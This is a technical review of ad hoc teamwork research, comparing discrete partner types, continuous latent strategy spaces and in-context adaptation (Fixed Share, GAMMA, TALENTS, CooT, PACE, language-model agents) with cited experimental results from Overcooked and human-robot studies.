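*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. An agent that can identify its partner and imitate any policy in this set can play a best response to any partner.

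Finding the set is much harder than defining it. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the set of all deterministic policies is a coverage set, but with six actions and only 100 states it has about $10^{78}$ members. Rahman and colleagues therefore search for a fixed number of pairs, each consisting of a partner and a response to it. The two members of a pair must score higher together than either does with a member of another pair, which stops the search from finding the same solution twice. Agents trained with these partners were more robust than agents trained by earlier methods across a wider range of two-player tasks. But the designer chooses the number of pairs, and the search may miss some of the responses an agent needs.

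In tag, every hiding place has its own best response, so no finite set covers them all exactly, but an approximate response may be good enough. The tag experiment with people counted a catch if the robot finished within half the circle's radius of the person, which allows an error of about 29 degrees in either direction along the circle. Seven evenly spaced prototypes therefore guarantee a catch if the robot always picks the nearest one.

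Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities in whichever state these differ most. Suppose every possible partner is within $\epsilon$ of someone on a finite list. For any partner, the ego agent's score $U$ is then close to its score with some listed partner:

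$$|U(\pi,\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma')|<\tfrac12\,\epsilon\,T^2 r_{\max}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the real partner, $\sigma'$ the listed one, $T$ the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward in one step. The result holds even with infinitely many possible partners. The bound grows with $T^2$ because a small early difference can affect every later step.

This makes the guarantee very weak for long tasks. In a 400-step Overcooked game with 20 points per soup, the bound is 1.6 million times $\epsilon$. To guarantee a difference of less than one soup, the list would have to match every partner's action probabilities to within about 0.00001 in every state.

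A finite set of strategies can do far better in practice than this bound implies. Villin and colleagues trained agents with nine strategies for a three-round prisoner's dilemma, then tested them with 512 random strategies, each within 0.5 of one of the nine. They measured regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score with the same partner. For the agent trained to minimise its worst regret, worst regret rose from 3.79 with the training strategies to 4.35 with the new ones. The theoretical limit on this rise was 22.5, even though a player could earn at most 15 points in the whole game.

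A short list of strategies also makes partners easier to identify. Suppose each worker hands over parts from the left either 80% or 20% of the time, and the robot is given these two types. After five hand-overs, the type that fits better is the correct one 94% of the time. Estimating the worker's probability from scratch, with a standard error of 0.05, takes 64 hand-overs. If the robot only has to choose a side to wait on, it doesn't need the extra precision. For a worker who uses the left 55% of the time, five hand-overs indicate the better side only 59% of the time, but a wrong choice makes little difference.

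Wang and colleagues compared continuous and discrete strategy spaces in SILI, whose stability reward depends on how far apart successive predictions of the partner's strategy are. Noise in the predictions looks like a change of strategy when $z$ is continuous, whereas small errors usually don't change the predicted category when $z$ is discrete. They found that the discrete version rewarded stability more consistently, though it distinguished fewer strategies.

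### Fixed Share and tracking regret

A robot with a list of types still has to track a partner who switches between them. Fixed Share is an algorithm for combining the predictions of several "experts" when the best expert may change. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced it in 1998, and according to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) they were the first to consider this problem. In partner modelling, each expert $j$ is a type, and its loss $\ell_t(j)$ measures how badly it predicted the partner's action at step $t$.

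Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the algorithm as two updates to the weight $w_t(j)$ of each of $N$ types:

$$v_{t+1}(j)=\frac{w_t(j)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(j)}}{\sum_i w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}},\qquad w_{t+1}(j)=(1-\alpha)\,v_{t+1}(j)+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

The first update moves weight away from types that predicted badly, at a speed set by $\eta$. The second shares a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among the types. Together, the two updates are a version of the switching Bayes filter described earlier if $\eta=1$ and the loss is the negative log probability that a type gave to the partner's action.

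Suppose there are ten types, with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\eta=1$. No type's weight can fall below 0.001. If the partner switches to another type that then predicts perfectly, while the old type has a loss of 1 at every step, the new type's weight catches up in about seven steps, however long the old type had led.

Tracking regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best sequence of types that switches a limited number of times. For a sequence with $m$ segments, and so $m-1$ switches, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a well-tuned Fixed Share satisfies

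$$\text{Regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{Tm}{2}\left(\ln N+\ln\frac{eT}{m}\right)}.$$

The bound requires losses between 0 and 1, but no assumptions about why or when the partner switches. For 2,400 steps, it gives:

| Types | Switches | Bound on total regret | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 159 | 0.07 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 190 | 0.08 |
| $10^{10}$ | 1 | 273 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 24 | 489 | 0.20 |

Going from 11 types to ten billion less than doubles the bound, because the number of types enters only through its logarithm. The main problem with a ten-dimensional grid is therefore computation, not the amount of evidence the agent would need to find the right cell. Somebody has to train ten billion responses, and the agent has to update ten billion weights at every step.

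Logarithmic growth in the number of types is less reassuring when a partner drifts. Over 120 rounds, a hider who moves 5 degrees per round travels 600 degrees. With 12 prototypes, the nearest one changes about 20 times, and with 72 it changes every round. A finer list has smaller rounding errors, but following the hider requires more switches, which increase the learner's loss more than extra types do.

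Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also extend the bound to comparison sequences that shift weight gradually from one type to another. Moving all the weight over 100 steps counts the same in the bound as moving it at once. However, the loss of such a mixture is the weighted average of the types' losses, so the bound doesn't compare the agent with one that models an in-between strategy.

Guarantees of this kind don't require a fixed, finite list either. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) covers lists that grow, and shows that letting the shared fraction fall as $1/t$ gives a bound nearly as good as if the number of switches were known in advance. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) proves a bound for Fixed Share with infinitely many experts, under suitable conditions on the loss. Such guarantees are therefore a weaker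 argument for finite sets than they first seem.

### GAMMA: training with a continuous range of partners

Liang and colleagues use a continuous space to generate training partners. Their method, GAMMA, starts with recordings of play by people or by a pool of simulated agents. It trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder that compresses each recording $\tau$ into a distribution over a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder that predicts the player's actions from $z$ and the history so far. Training maximises

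$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Bigl[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{0..t-1})\Bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid\tau)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so a random draw from that distribution should decode into a plausible player.

In every training episode, GAMMA draws a new $z$ of 16 numbers and lets the decoder play as the partner. It trains a single agent, the "cooperator", to maximize average reward across these partners. The cooperator never receives $z$ and has no other explicit description of the partner's strategy, but its network has a memory, so it can adapt to a partner from what it sees.

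Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA with 80 people in two kitchens, the second being the one with two kinds of soup. They built pools of simulated partners in three ways. FCP trains several agents by self-play and keeps copies from different stages of training. MEP also rewards variety across the pool. CoMeDi searches for agents that score badly with one another. For each pool, they compared a cooperator trained directly with the pool to one trained with a VAE that had learned from it.

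| Pool | Counter Circuit: pool alone | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: pool alone | Multi-strategy Counter: GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |

GAMMA scored higher in all six comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant except the one with MEP in Counter Circuit. This is fairly direct evidence for training with a continuous range of partners, because both methods in each comparison start from the same pool. It's less clear that the intermediate strategies produced the gain. The decoder imitates the original agents imperfectly, so the cooperator may also have benefited from practising with partners who made more varied mistakes.

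A continuous space built by interpolation includes infinitely many strategies but can still leave out one that people use. CoMeDi scored low in the second kitchen because its pool contained no agents that made tomato soup. The VAE therefore never generated one, and the cooperator never learned to use tomatoes.

A small amount of human data can move the sampling towards the right region. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the VAE on recordings of people, encoded the same recordings, averaged the codes, and drew training partners from around that average. This version had the highest average score in both kitchens, 91 and 93. In the second kitchen, an agent trained with an ordinary imitation of human play scored 85, but the difference was not significant.

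In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues also gave the cooperator the partner's $z$ as an input. The cooperator learned faster and at first reached a higher reward in the second kitchen, but then got worse with further training, which they attribute to overfitting the encoder. The continuous space therefore worked well for generating training partners, but not yet for describing the current partner to the cooperator.

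### TALENTS: a continuous space divided into types

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* introduced TALENTS in 2025. It uses a similar VAE but then divides the latent space into types. The encoder turns 50 steps of play into a $z$ of eight numbers, and the decoder predicts the next 50 actions, so $z$ has to capture what the player is trying to do over a longer period.

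TALENTS groups the codes with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres. It chooses $K$ using a silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest cluster. In the Open kitchen, this gave 11 clusters.

For each training episode, TALENTS picks a cluster, draws a $z$ from around its centre and uses the decoder as the partner. The cooperator is given the cluster, and each cluster has its own learned adjustments that make some actions more likely and others less. During play, the agent compares each cluster's predictions with what the partner does, updates the clusters' weights with Fixed Share, and uses the adjustments for the highest-weighted cluster.

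The fuller version, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, compares TALENTS with GAMMA and with a simpler baseline agent trained directly with the pool. The kitchens are harder than usual, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. The table averages the published scores over three training pools. The test partners were 12 agents from outside those pools, each with different preferences, such as chopping ingredients or avoiding deliveries.

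| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained directly with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

TALENTS had the highest score with every pool in the first three kitchens, although with one pool in Ring it beat the baseline by only 648 points to 640. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a dish alone, the baseline won with all three pools. The baseline also won in this kitchen in the 2025 paper that introduced TALENTS, which used different agents, scoring 70 points to GAMMA's 41 and TALENTS' 28.

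The researchers suggest that this kitchen divides the work so clearly that the agent gains little from identifying its partner's strategy. Many of the generated partners are also unskilled, and an agent that depends completely on an unskilled partner rarely delivers anything, so it gets little reward to learn from. TALENTS also samples these partners more often during training, which makes the problem worse. An agent can therefore lose more from poor practice in the basic task than it gains from recognising partner types.

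Another test compared TALENTS with a version that updated its weights without sharing, and replaced the partner at step 1,200 of a 2,400-step game. The version without sharing had built up so much weight on the first partner's cluster that it failed to adjust to the second, and it earned less in the second half. This supports using Fixed Share over updating weights without it. It doesn't favour types over a continuous description, because both versions used the same clusters, and the test replaced one partner with another instead of letting one drift.

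The regret guarantee also explains less of TALENTS' success than it may appear to. With the published settings of $\eta=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.4$, the general form of the bound allows a regret of more than 2.5 per step, even though the loss can't exceed 1. The 40% share at every step also makes the agent's choice of cluster depend mostly on the partner's last few actions. The bound applies to an agent that spreads its choices according to the weights, whereas TALENTS always follows the leading cluster. It also limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, not the reward that the team loses. The paper's claim that TALENTS will do no worse with a novel partner than the best response to the closest known strategy therefore doesn't follow from the bound.

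The online study recruited 119 people. Each played one four-minute game with each of the three agents in one of three kitchens: Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the simpler baseline. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. The main result combines the three kitchens, so it doesn't show whether the baseline also did better with people in Forced Coordination.

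### What the comparison doesn't isolate

TALENTS beat GAMMA with people and in most of the simulated tests, but not necessarily because it uses types. Its cooperator, unlike GAMMA's, receives information about its partner. TALENTS also updates an explicit estimate during play, predicts further ahead and chooses its training partners differently. Any of these differences could account for the higher scores.

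Even when a generative method beats direct training with a pool, the pool's size may not be the reason. Villin and colleagues trained agents for a cooking game with a finite pool of ten partners. Choosing training partners at random led to an average of 151 points with unfamiliar partners, while giving more weight to the partners the agent did worst with raised the average to 196. They added no new strategies, so a low score after training with a pool doesn't prove that the pool was too small.

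TALENTS avoids using a continuous description during play on the grounds that encoding a new partner's recent actions and acting on the resulting $z$ can be brittle. People behave differently from the simulated players used to train the encoder. The overfitting in GAMMA's preliminary experiment fits this concern. However, an agent could use a continuous space without relying on an encoder, by testing many values of $z$ and keeping those whose decoded actions match the partner's, as BAIT's particle filter does with its guesses about a driver.

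Clustering doesn't solve the underlying problem either. The same researchers acknowledge that TALENTS can truly generalise only to partners who behave much like those in its training data. If a person does something that the learned space doesn't represent, the nearest cluster will be a poor guide, and so may any other $z$ in the space.

### The closest ablations

The most relevant ablation varied the number of clusters in TALENTS, in the Open kitchen:

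| Clusters | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 651 | 28 |
| 2 | 702 | 12 |
| 4 | 620 | 39 |
| 8 | 741 | 79 |
| 11 | 866 | 15 |
| 14 | 725 | 41 |
| 16 | 649 | 26 |

With one cluster, the agent can't distinguish partners, so the 215-point gain with 11 clusters suggests that some description of the partner helps. The gain disappears with 16 clusters, so finer distinctions don't always help. Each new cluster adds a separate set of adjustments to learn and leaves less practice for the others. A continuous description would let neighbouring strategies share that practice, so the drop after 11 shows the harm of dividing the space too finely and isn't evidence against a continuous space. The scores are also erratic, with four clusters doing worse than one, and they come from a single kitchen.

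Other recent systems combine the two approaches. *PACT* (2025) represents teammates in a continuous space but trains it to keep different kinds of teammates apart. Adding this separation improved coordination in an ablation, which suggests that a continuous space works better if it preserves distinct types. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) converts recent play into a continuous code, then into a probability for each team in a known pool. These probabilities can represent a partner as 60% like one team and 40% like another. TALENTS loses this information when it acts only on the leading cluster.

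An agent can also limit its own behaviour to a few options without limiting how it describes its partner. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an agent that switches among five or six learned skills, such as ways of sharing a cramped kitchen. The network that picks the skill has a memory of recent play. With 19 people, this agent scored higher than HiPT, which also uses skills, in all five standard kitchens. The reported improvement of 22% to 47% matches the range in the paper that introduced IAD, so the two papers may describe the same study. It seems an agent can play Overcooked well with only a few skills, but the study didn't compare this agent with a continuous version.

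### An experiment that could decide

The ablation in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025), a single-agent study, is a template for testing this question. It compares versions of one system with different latent spaces, including continuous, mixture and discrete ones.

A similar test for partners could train one VAE and then three cooperators, all with the same network, training partners and amount of practice. One would receive the partner's full $z$, another only the nearest of $K$ cluster centres, and the third an average of the centres, weighted by how likely each one is. Each input should be a list of eight numbers, so that the cooperators with clusters could also apply what they learn about one cluster to nearby ones. During play, all three should infer $z$ by the same method, such as weighting many candidates by how well they predict the partner. The second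 would then switch to the nearest centre, and the third to the weighted average.

The test partners should include some at the cluster centres, some halfway between them and some that move steadily from one centre to another. Others should switch abruptly or come from outside the training data. The experimenters could vary $K$ and the amount of play the agent sees, then measure how much less reward it earns than the best response to each partner.

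Researchers comparing the two approaches should also check how much the choice of response matters in each task. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, includes an evaluation that pairs each test teammate with the best responses to all the other teammates. If most of these mismatched pairs score well, a few responses will be enough, and a continuous space has little to add. Tasks where the mismatched pairs score badly are the informative ones. If the clustered agents still kept up with drifting partners in those tasks, the case for a continuous space would be weak.

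The same agents could then play with people whom the experimenters pay to change strategy gradually, for example by slightly raising the bonus for deliveries and lowering the bonus for chopping in each game. People wouldn't follow the bonuses exactly, but the experimenters would know roughly when each person was between two types.

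## Can an agent adapt from the interaction history alone?

GAMMA's cooperator received no description of its partner, but it could still adapt because its network had a memory. Many agents work this way, with no separate variable for the partner's strategy and no list of types. Their weights stay fixed during play, so they adapt only through the interaction history, which the network takes as input. This is in-context adaptation, which the learning agents of Weis and colleagues also used within each game of the prisoner's dilemma.

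### What the network has to remember

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at every step from the latest observation $o_t$:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},o_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(a\mid h_t).$$

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead takes the recent interaction record as input and learns which parts of it matter for the next action. In both cases, training pairs the agent with many partners and adjusts a single set of weights to do well on average. Because the weights are the same for every partner, the agent can respond differently to two partners only on the basis of their histories. Training therefore favours remembering whatever distinguishes partners who need different responses.

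Sometimes the agent has to remember very little. With the worker who hands over parts from the left either 80% or 20% of the time, the robot only has to remember how many more hand-overs have come from the left than from the right. A recurrent network could learn to keep this running total without anyone telling it there are two types of worker.

If the worker switches, this total is as slow to adjust as the Bayesian update with no term for switching. A network trained with workers who switch could learn to shrink the total by, say, 20% before adding 1 for left or subtracting 1 for right. The total then never rises above 5, and four contrary hand-overs in a row are enough to make it negative. Training only with constant partners does not reward shrinking the total, because old evidence about a constant partner is as good as new evidence.

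### When a partner representation emerges

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* tested whether agents learn to represent their partners when training rewards only the task. The agent was a small recurrent network that played Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. An extra action let the agent choose which of these two jobs the partner did.

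To look for a representation of the partner, the researchers recorded the trained network's hidden states during games with 46 partners. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers based on weighted sums of the hidden values, to predict how fast the partner was at each job. If a probe succeeds on games it was not trained on, the hidden state contains the partner's speed in a form that is easy to extract. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner.

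Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. It was lower for agents trained with one constant partner, and lowest for agents trained with varied partners that couldn't assign the jobs. Training with varied partners was therefore not enough, because an agent that can't act on its partner's strengths gains little from remembering them.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the agent uses it. The agents' behaviour suggests they did, because those trained with varied partners tended to give each partner the job it did faster. A more direct test would replace the hidden state with one recorded while the agent worked with a different partner, then check whether the agent assigns the jobs differently.

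The researchers also replaced the partner halfway through a game with one whose strengths were reversed. Soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested, and the agent moved its partner to the other job. But half of the agent's training games had included a similar switch, so it had practised discarding what it had learned about an earlier partner. The result doesn't show that an agent trained without such switches would recover.

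In another experiment, the agent saw only its own square, the direction it faced and what it was holding. It delivered 9.43 soups per game with unfamiliar partners of varying competence, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a network with no memory. The interaction history can therefore be useful even if the agent never sees its partner, as in the tower task.

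### Rewarding actions that reveal the partner

Sometimes an agent learns little about its partner unless it explores. PACE, the method in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, trains agents to do this. In its version of Overcooked, each partner handles only the ingredients and dishes of one favourite recipe out of nine. A wall hides half of the kitchen, so the agent may have to walk round it to see what the partner is doing, even though this earns no immediate reward.

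During training, PACE adds a bonus to the task reward:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+c\,P(\text{true partner}\mid\text{history}).$$

The probability comes from a classifier that predicts which of the 18 training partners the agent is playing with. Guessing at random would give each partner a probability of about 0.06. If looking round the wall raises the true partner's probability to 0.9, then with $c=0.2$ the bonus rises from about 0.01 to 0.18 per step. PACE gradually reduces $c$ to zero, so by the end of training the agent maximises only the task reward. PACE needs the partners' identities only during training.

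With nine unfamiliar partners, PACE succeeded 55.3% of the time. Without the bonus, success fell to 17.3%, because the agents settled into never looking behind the wall. In a simplified poker game, PACE agents played more aggressively in the first ten hands, which revealed the opponent's card more often. They gave up some reward early on but earned more overall than agents trained by the other methods.

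PACE summarises the history by averaging over the steps in each game and then over the games. After five games with one partner, the first game with a replacement therefore counts for only a sixth of the summary. The training partners never changed, so PACE adds the separate rule mentioned earlier, which clears the history if a game's score is less than 80% of the way from the worst score so far to the best. For example, if scores have ranged from 10 to 30, any score below 26 triggers the rule. Ordinary noise could often trigger it too, and it would miss a change of strategy that left the score high. PACE therefore adapts to a constant partner from the history alone, but relies on an explicit detector when the partner changes.

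### CooT: predicting the best response from past games

The Coordination Transformer, or CooT, learns by imitation. Its training data comes from recorded games in which each of 36 simulated partners played with a best-response policy for that partner. Many of the partners have hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up onions. Each training example consists of five games with one partner, a separately sampled game state, and the action that the best-response policy would take in that state. CooT learns to predict the action. Because the state doesn't continue the recorded games, CooT can't succeed simply by extending a recording and has to use the games to infer what the partner is like.

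CooT starts with an empty context when it meets a new partner. After each game, it adds the game's states and its own actions and rewards to the context, which holds only the last five games. During a game, it also receives the last few states. If the partner changes strategy mid-game, those states are CooT's only evidence of the change until the game ends.

CooT averaged 69 points with unfamiliar simulated partners across five kitchens. HSP, which uses reinforcement learning to train one recurrent policy with partners who have hidden preferences, averaged 56, and updating its weights during play didn't improve that average. A recurrent network that imitated the same best responses as CooT, but remembered only the current game, averaged 53.

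About three-quarters of CooT's lead over HSP came from one kitchen, where CooT scored 102 points. An imitation model given no information about the partner scored 99 there, so adaptation can't explain much of that lead. The best evidence for adaptation comes from a kitchen with several recipes, where CooT scored 46 and the best alternative scored 30. CooT's score in this kitchen kept improving over 50 games with the same partner.

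A version of PACE averaged only 36 points in the same tests. But the researchers had built PACE's classifier and bonus into another agent, and because the players could see the whole kitchen, they had less to gain from exploring.

CooT also scored higher with a context of five games (41 points) than with one (34) or seven (36). The researchers attribute the drop at seven to outdated information. But the partners in this test never changed, so the only outdated information in the older games could be how CooT itself used to play. The drop is also not much larger than the variation between training runs.

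The partner-switch test mentioned earlier gives more direct evidence. It used three partners: one penalised for standing still (active), one rewarded for it (still), and one penalised for picking up dishes (dish-averse). The table shows how many games CooT needed after each unannounced switch to reach its usual score with the new partner:

| Switch | Games to recover |
|---|---|
| Active to still | 6 |
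| Still to active | 5 |
| Active to dish-averse | 6 |
| Dish-averse to active | 2 |
| Still to dish-averse | 2 |
| Dish-averse to still | 1 |

CooT always recovered within six games, and took 3.67 on average. The old partner's games take five games to drop out of its context, so three of the six recoveries were no faster than waiting for that to happen. In the other three, CooT recovered while most of its context still came from the old partner. It may have given more weight to recent games, or the two partners may have called for similar responses.

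In the study with people, 36 participants played eight games with each of four agents. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT, 53.0 with an agent trained with a varied pool of partners (MEP), 51.0 with a plain imitation agent and 40.5 with HSP. Half of them chose CooT as the best partner. They rated it only slightly more adaptive than MEP (3.1 against 2.9), and one participant complained that it "refused to adapt to my strategy". The study didn't include an agent with an explicit strategy model, and nobody asked the participants to change how they played.

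### Language models with unfamiliar partners

A language model can adapt in context, without training with partners in that game, if its prompt includes the record of play. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two models each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move. Most models could solve at least part of a maze alone, but nearly all did significantly worse with a copy of themselves.

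In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates as row then column and the other read them as column then row. Neither noticed that they hadn't agreed on a convention. A stronger model, o3, avoided this by proposing a notation in its first message.

In the main tests, partners stayed the same throughout. In another test, Davidson and colleagues replaced one of the models after two to eight messages. Having a strong model start the conversation before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap. This test measured the value of a good start, not whether the remaining model detected the change of partner.

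*ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) used a language model to sort unfamiliar Overcooked partners into types from short records of their behaviour. Giving the model examples of similar records improved adaptation. This helps identify a new partner, which is a different problem from noticing that a familiar one has changed.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared teams of identical models with mixed teams. The agents could write notes and send messages, but by default their history contained only the last eight observations and actions. Outdated behavior soon drops out of such a short history, but an agent would miss a teammate's slow drift unless it had kept notes on the teammate's earlier behavior.

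Three other tests did include some kind of change. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched a scripted opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their results table, the language model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, and people took 5.4. But only ten people took part, and the table contradicts the paper's introduction, which states that people adapted faster.

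Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in Overcooked with partners who moved between jobs such as plating and washing. Each partner followed a fixed policy for choosing jobs. In one kitchen, an existing language-model agent identified its partner's current job 78% of the time. Yet in 41% of the decisions where its estimate was right, it started or continued a job that didn't complement the partner's. Often it was still carrying out a plan from before the partner changed jobs.

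Goel and colleagues added a Bayesian tracker that interrupts the plan when the partner's actions become unlikely given a stable, confident estimate of the partner's job. Accuracy barely changed, at 79%, but the share of mismatched decisions fell to 20%. Using the tracker only to interrupt plans generally worked better than only adding its estimate to the prompt. A language model can therefore have the right information in its context and still act on it too late.

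In *NestRL* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6.1 always succeeded with partners who didn't adapt to it, and succeeded 89% of the time with adaptive partners whose abilities matched its own. With adaptive partners whose abilities differed, it succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 77% for an agent trained with adaptive partners using NestRL. The GPT-6.1 agent's success rate also varied more from one partner to another.

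### Compared with explicit strategy models

Adapting from the history saves the designer from defining types or a strategy space, but the agent still needs varied partners to train with. Cutting the number of training partners from 36 to 12 lowered CooT's score by 24% and plain imitation's by 42%. CooT also needs a best response to each training partner. A filter with two known types needs much less data if the types are right. A language model needs no partner-specific training, but in tests by Goel and colleagues, TALENTS or GAMMA scored higher than every language-model agent in seven of nine settings.

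How quickly an agent adapts depends more on when it updates its information than on whether it has an explicit strategy variable. A recurrent agent and TALENTS can both respond within a game, while CooT gets most of its new evidence between games.

Explicit models are easier to inspect. A designer can read a belief such as "80% likely to be washing dishes" directly and attach a rule to it, as Goel and colleagues did. To get the same information from a recurrent network, the designer has to train a probe using partners whose traits are known. If a robot keeps getting in a worker's way, an explicit belief makes it easier to tell whether the robot misjudged the worker or chose a bad response.

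The evidence on partners unlike those in training is mixed. CooT scored 38 in one kitchen, while PLASTIC, which chooses among stored best responses using a belief over known types, scored 19. But PLASTIC also did worse than plain imitation, which scored 26, so it is a weak example of an explicit partner model. GAMMA came closer to CooT. In one kitchen, both scored about 30 in the first game with a new partner, and CooT then improved. In another, CooT led by 21 to 10 in the first game, when its context was still empty, and averaged only 23 over ten games, so most of that lead did not come from adaptation.

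Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, report much worse results. They trained several in-context learners, including the method CooT is based on, on recordings of play with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. They then tested them with hand-written partners that followed quite different rules. In six familiar kitchens, the learners averaged between 7.4 and 8.3 points, while random actions scored 7.4. Scores stayed flat over 100 games with the same partner. Longer histories, larger networks and a recurrent memory made little difference.

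Some of these kitchens may be poor tests of adaptation. In four of the six, random actions scored within five points of the two main learners with every type of partner, and the most capable partners earned about 40 points almost regardless of what the agent did. If a best response would have scored little more, the agents had little to gain by adapting. A fifth kitchen, where wrong deliveries lose points, gives stronger evidence of a failure to adapt. The method behind CooT averaged −16 there, while random actions averaged 0. The agent could have improved by delivering less, and its history contained the penalties, but it didn't change its behaviour.

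CooT may have done better partly because its test partners' hidden preferences came from the same kind of generator as those of many of its training partners. Jing and colleagues also kept every partner fixed, so their agents failed at a simpler task than adapting to a partner whose strategy drifts.

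## Should an agent follow its partner or lead it?

An agent that adapts well to fixed partners can still fail with a partner who is adapting to it. Suppose a robot and a worker often meet in a narrow aisle. They pass easily if both keep left or both keep right, but otherwise they block each other. Each does whatever the other did last time. If the robot keeps left and the worker keeps right, the robot will keep right next time and the worker will keep left. They will go on swapping forever, although either would succeed at the next meeting if the other kept to the same side as before.

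The problem disappears if one stays put while the other switches. If both stay put, they remain blocked. If each switches with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one does is $2p(1-p)$. This is at most 1/2, so choosing at random takes at least two further meetings on average, while a pair with a leader needs only one. If keeping left is better because there is a machine on the right, the leader also determines whether the pair settles on the better convention.

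LOLA and RILI try to influence the other agent, but most agents designed for unfamiliar partners learn only to follow, because they train with partners who each stick to one convention. As Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay*, such an agent accepts its partner's convention even when the partner could have switched to a better one.

### Estimating a person's willingness to adapt

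In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues designed a robot that leads people who are willing to change and gives way to people who are not. In their task, a person and a robot have to rotate a table before carrying it out of a room. Turning the table so that the robot faces the door is safer, because the robot's sensors can then detect the exit, but the person doesn't know this. The table turns only if both push in the same direction.

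Their bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that people base each choice on the last $k$ steps. If the person and the robot have been pushing in different directions, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise insists on their own. The model also allows a small chance of a random action. The robot can't observe $\alpha$, the person's adaptability, so it keeps a belief $b(\alpha)$ over five values from 0 to 1. Ignoring the random actions, the update after a disagreement is

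$$b'(\alpha)\propto\begin{cases}\alpha\,b(\alpha) & \text{if the person switches}\\(1-\alpha)\,b(\alpha) & \text{if the person insists.}\end{cases}$$

If the robot starts with equal probabilities for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its average estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.5. The estimate rises to 0.75 if the person switches and falls to 0.25 if the person insists. If the person insists again, it falls to 0.17.

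The robot weighs the benefit of leading against the time lost in disagreement. Suppose turning the table the robot's way is worth 10, turning it the person's way is worth 6, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1. If the robot holds out for one more step before giving way, it gets 10 if the person switches and 5 if not. This averages $5+5\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the person switches, so holding out is better than giving way at once if $\alpha$ is above 0.2. The robot should therefore hold out until the person has insisted twice, then give way.

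If the memory length $k$ is too short, the person and the robot can keep swapping directions. This happened in 23% of cases in a pilot study with 30 people, where Nikolaidis and colleagues set $k=1$. When a person returned to their original direction, the robot had just been pushing that way itself, so it interpreted the move as the person adapting. With $k=3$, the robot could recognise that the person was returning to an old preference.

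The main online study had 69 participants, split evenly into three groups. All of them initially preferred the worse direction, which the experimenters had made look closer. In the group that worked with the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people (57%) ended up using the better direction. In the group that used cross-training, where the person and robot swap roles so the robot can learn the person's preference, only 6 of 23 (26%) did.

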